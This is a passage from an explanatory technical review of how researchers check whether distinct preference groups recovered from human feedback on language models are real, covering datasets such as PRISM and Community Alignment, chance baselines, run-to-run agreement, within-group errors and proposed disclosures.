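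Li and colleagues also used 2,400 comparisons from PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues' dataset of simulated people. The 12 profiles differed in age range, sex and race. The correct mode for each comparison is the profile that made it. But two profiles may have the same goals, and a method that correctly merged them would lose accuracy.

Scores on these tests need a careful baseline because recovered modes have no fixed order, and Li and colleagues pair them with the true groups in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. With 12 profiles, random labels are right 8% of the time if the pairing is fixed in advance. If the pairing is instead chosen to suit the 258 test comparisons, random labels would score about 18%, because some pairings fit better by chance. The older mixture methods scored 18% to 20%, so they may have learned nothing about the profiles. MoPLEx's 57% is far above chance,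 but differences between the profiles' prompts or responses may account for part of it.

### Real people with recorded identities

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The researchers recruited the participants online in late 2023, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The participants all spoke English, and the group was more white, Western and educated than the world population. They first described their values and what they wanted from a language model, then held 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 responses on a sliding scale. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to the participant's profile.

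The average participant had about five conversations and rated 46 responses, which is enough to check whether a person's answers are consistent. However, participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common in certain demographic groups. A method could therefore sort people by what they talk about instead of what they prefer.

Community Alignment, a dataset from researchers at Meta, makes it easier to compare people directly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

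Neither dataset records anyone's true goal. Country, age or education can't stand in for it, because people who share these traits often disagree. The most reliable information is which answers came from the same person. If that person's goal is stable, a correct method should usually put those answers in the same mode.

Real data can also fail to show a goal that people have. Zhang and colleagues studied two well-known dimensions of human values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. When language models wrote four responses to an everyday prompt by ordinary random sampling, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% a security-focused one. If every response is secular, people's choices can't show who would have preferred a traditional one.

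They found that PRISM has this problem. Four standard training methods had trouble learning any of these values from its responses. All four did better when a single model wrote four responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. Of these sets, 60% included a traditional response and 53% a security-focused one. Community Alignment uses responses generated this way. A method may therefore find no second goal in PRISM because the data lacks the necessary comparisons.

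Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using responses written to differ in values. People within each country varied widely, but their average scores clustered around one peak near the middle of each dimension rather than forming separate groups. A model with two distinct modes on these dimensions would therefore be a doubtful description of the population.

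One peak doesn't rule out groups, however. Each person saw 20 prompts, and about 14 of them concerned the two dimensions, perhaps seven for each. If someone chooses the two extremes 30% of the time each and the balanced response 40% of the time, their average over seven choices has a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally large groups would then produce two peaks only if their centres were about 0.3 or more apart.

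### Why better prediction is not enough

Wrong goals can predict new answers as well as the right ones, so predictive accuracy, the easiest thing to measure with real people, can't by itself show that the recovered goals are real. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, one that prefers option A with probability 0.8 and one that prefers it with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences predicts the overall rate of 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

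With only one question, reversing the groups is harmless because the recovered modes have no names and can be listed in either order. It matters when people also answer a second question, such as a choice between C and D, and an alternative mixture reverses the groups on that question only.

| | True groups | Rival groups |
|---|---|---|
| First group picks A / picks C | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% |
| Second group picks A / picks C | 20% / 20% | 20% / 80% |
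| Everyone together picks A / picks C | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| People who picked A also pick C | 68% | 32% |

If each person answers only one question, the two mixtures give every new answer the same probability, so no amount of test data could show which is true. But a system that relied on the false one would serve people badly. After learning that someone prefers A, it would offer them D, though most people who prefer A want C.

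The last row shows that the mixtures can be told apart if the same people answer both questions. The average of −log P per person is then 1.32 for the true groups, 1.39 for a model without groups, and 1.59 for the rival, so the rival is worse than having no groups. A prediction test is therefore much more informative if it scores several answers from one person together.

Even then, this check can only rule out goals that predict worse. For example, the shared rewards that described Dana, Eli and Femi could be replaced with completely different ones that make the same predictions about them.

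### Do different runs find the same goals?

A developer can fit the same data several times from different starting points, match the modes from two runs and count how many people are in the same mode both times. With two modes of equal size and 100 people, unrelated runs would agree on about 54 people after the best matching. Agreement close to 54 means the modes depend mostly on the starting point.

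High agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run can make the same mistake. Greedy extraction with plenty of data would return the same compromise between speed, gentleness and tidiness each time. Runs that start from the same K-means groups, as in the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, are also unlikely to differ much. A harder test is to fit the modes separately to two halves of the annotators, then check whether both sets of modes sort a third group of people the same way.

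Snoswell and colleagues compared different starting points in simulated worlds and found that random starts recovered the true goals less accurately. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, and MoPLEx's clustering accuracy on UltraFeedback varied by about 2 points. They didn't report whether the three runs grouped the same rankings together. Two runs can each group 70% of the rankings correctly and still disagree on more than half of them, if they make mistakes on different rankings.

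### Do a person's answers stay in one mode?

For another check, the developer sets some people's answers aside before fitting. The developer then splits each of those people's answers in half, assigns each half to a mode separately, and counts how often both halves are assigned to the same mode.

Suppose people fall into two equally large groups and choose their own group's option 80% of the time on every question. If each person's answers are split into two halves of five, the majority choice is the same in both halves for 89% of people. It would be the same for 50% if everyone were indifferent, and for 66% if there were no groups and individual rates varied evenly between 20% and 80%. A result above chance therefore shows that people differ in a stable way, but not that they form distinct groups.

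If the two halves contain conversations on different topics, a match is less likely to be due to the topic. People whose goals change, like the driver who is sometimes in a hurry, will match less often if the halves come from different days. On Community Alignment, a developer could also restrict the check to prompts that many people judged, so that everyone is compared on the same responses.

This check seems to be rare for language models, partly because of how the methods work. Li and colleagues ignore who made each ranking. Chidambaram and colleagues combine all of a person's answers, so their method assumes the consistency that the check is supposed to test.

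### How large are the errors within groups?

An average over all answers gives little weight to small groups. If 900 comparisons come from one group and 100 from another, a model that scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second averages 1.8 per comparison. Giving both groups equal weight lowers the average to 1.

Imai and colleagues ran this check on PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a small Llama model with ordinary DPO and measured how much more probable it made the answers people preferred than those they rejected. On both datasets, the results varied widely with annotators' education level. The levels with the fewest annotators tended to score below the average, even when every level had equal weight.

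Scores for small groups are also noisy. Imai and colleagues tested on 425 examples per dataset, so a group that supplied 3% of them would have only about 13. Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer groups, such as combinations of age, gender and religion, make this worse.

The groups in this check have to come from outside the model, because measuring errors within the recovered modes can be circular, as with MoPLEx's ranking accuracy. Recorded traits such as education avoid this problem, but they can only show which people the model serves badly. People with the same education may still belong to several modes.

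### Do people recognise their goal?

The most direct check is to show people the choices their mode would make on new questions, next to the choices of another mode, and ask which set is closer to what they want. If 32 of 50 people picked their own mode, guessing would produce a result at least that good about 3% of the time. Showing choices is safer than showing written descriptions, because many people would accept a vague, flattering description of any goal.

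The questions must also be about something on which the modes differ. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were to them on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, so nearly everyone would recognise a goal that included these qualities. Participants were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

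If someone doesn't recognise a goal recovered from their feedback, that doesn't prove the goal is wrong. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people had called important and the reasons they later gave for their choices. The conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task may explain the difference. Someone might therefore reject a goal that predicts their choices well, and a developer would have to decide whether to trust the choices or the person's own account. The explanations in Community Alignment could help if readers who don't know how the method sorted people tried to match each explanation to a mode.

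Asking people to confirm or reject the goals attributed to them appears to be the least tried of the checks. The main tests of EM-DPO, MiCRo and MoPLEx used simulated annotators or rating criteria, so there was no one to ask.

### Four things to disclose

*Position* used simulations to show how a good pooled fit can hide large errors within groups. It proposes that papers on this subject disclose four things, and the examples here show what each disclosure could reveal.

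- The composition of the subgroups, meaning which groups supplied the data and in what shares. If a group supplied only 2% of the answers, its recovered goal will be unreliable, and a group that supplied none can't have a mode.
- The posterior within each subgroup, which is the range of preferences that remain plausible for that group given the data. A single estimate could look equally precise for a group with 10,000 answers and a group with 50.
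- The size of the identification gap, or how much the groups' preferences could change without any change in the fit. In the example with two questions, the chance that someone who picks A also picks C could be either 68% or 32%, and anonymous answers couldn't settle which.
- The sensitivity of the results to the assumed mixture. Suppose 62% of people pick an option, and a developer assumes that members of the larger group pick it 90% of the time. If that group makes up 60% of people, the others must pick the option 20% of the time, but if it makes up 50%, they must pick it 34% of the time.

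The last two items would be the most useful for checking recovered goals, because they show how much of the result comes from assumptions rather than answers. Full disclosure still wouldn't prove that the paper chose the right groups, since it could report precise results for every age group when the real disagreement is within age groups.

### Crowd labels that no method learned well

Zhou and Biyik (2026) illustrate why these checks are needed in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their method, PreferenceEKF, learns one neural reward function and selects the questions expected to be most informative. To save computation, it tracks uncertainty about only a few hundred combinations of the network's weights. In tests on 12 robot control tasks with simulated answers, it matched or beat four other methods after 60 questions.

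The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected from crowd workers in 2023. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. In the main text, Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor predictions to several modes in people's preferences. In the appendix, they call this only the likely cause, and they didn't test it.

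The crowd workers' labels could be harder to predict even if everyone had the same goal. The simulated answers followed the Bradley-Terry rule that the methods assume, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. Crowd workers may have made more mistakes, or they may all have judged the movements by something other than a sum of rewards over time.

Zhou and Biyik suggest extending their method with particle filters, which can represent several candidate reward functions at once. This wouldn't recover several goals if the method still assumes that one reward function produced all the answers, because more data would usually make it settle on the best single compromise. The filter would have to track whole mixtures of reward functions, as the sampling method of Myers and colleagues does.

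Zhou and Biyik's explanation would be fairly easy to test if the labels came with worker IDs. A developer could fit a one-mode model and a two-mode model to some of the workers' answers, then compare how well each predicts several answers at a time from each remaining worker. If several goals are the cause, the two-mode model should predict better, and each worker's answers should mostly fit one mode. If the workers were just careless, adding a second mode with a conflicting goal should improve the predictions little or not at all.
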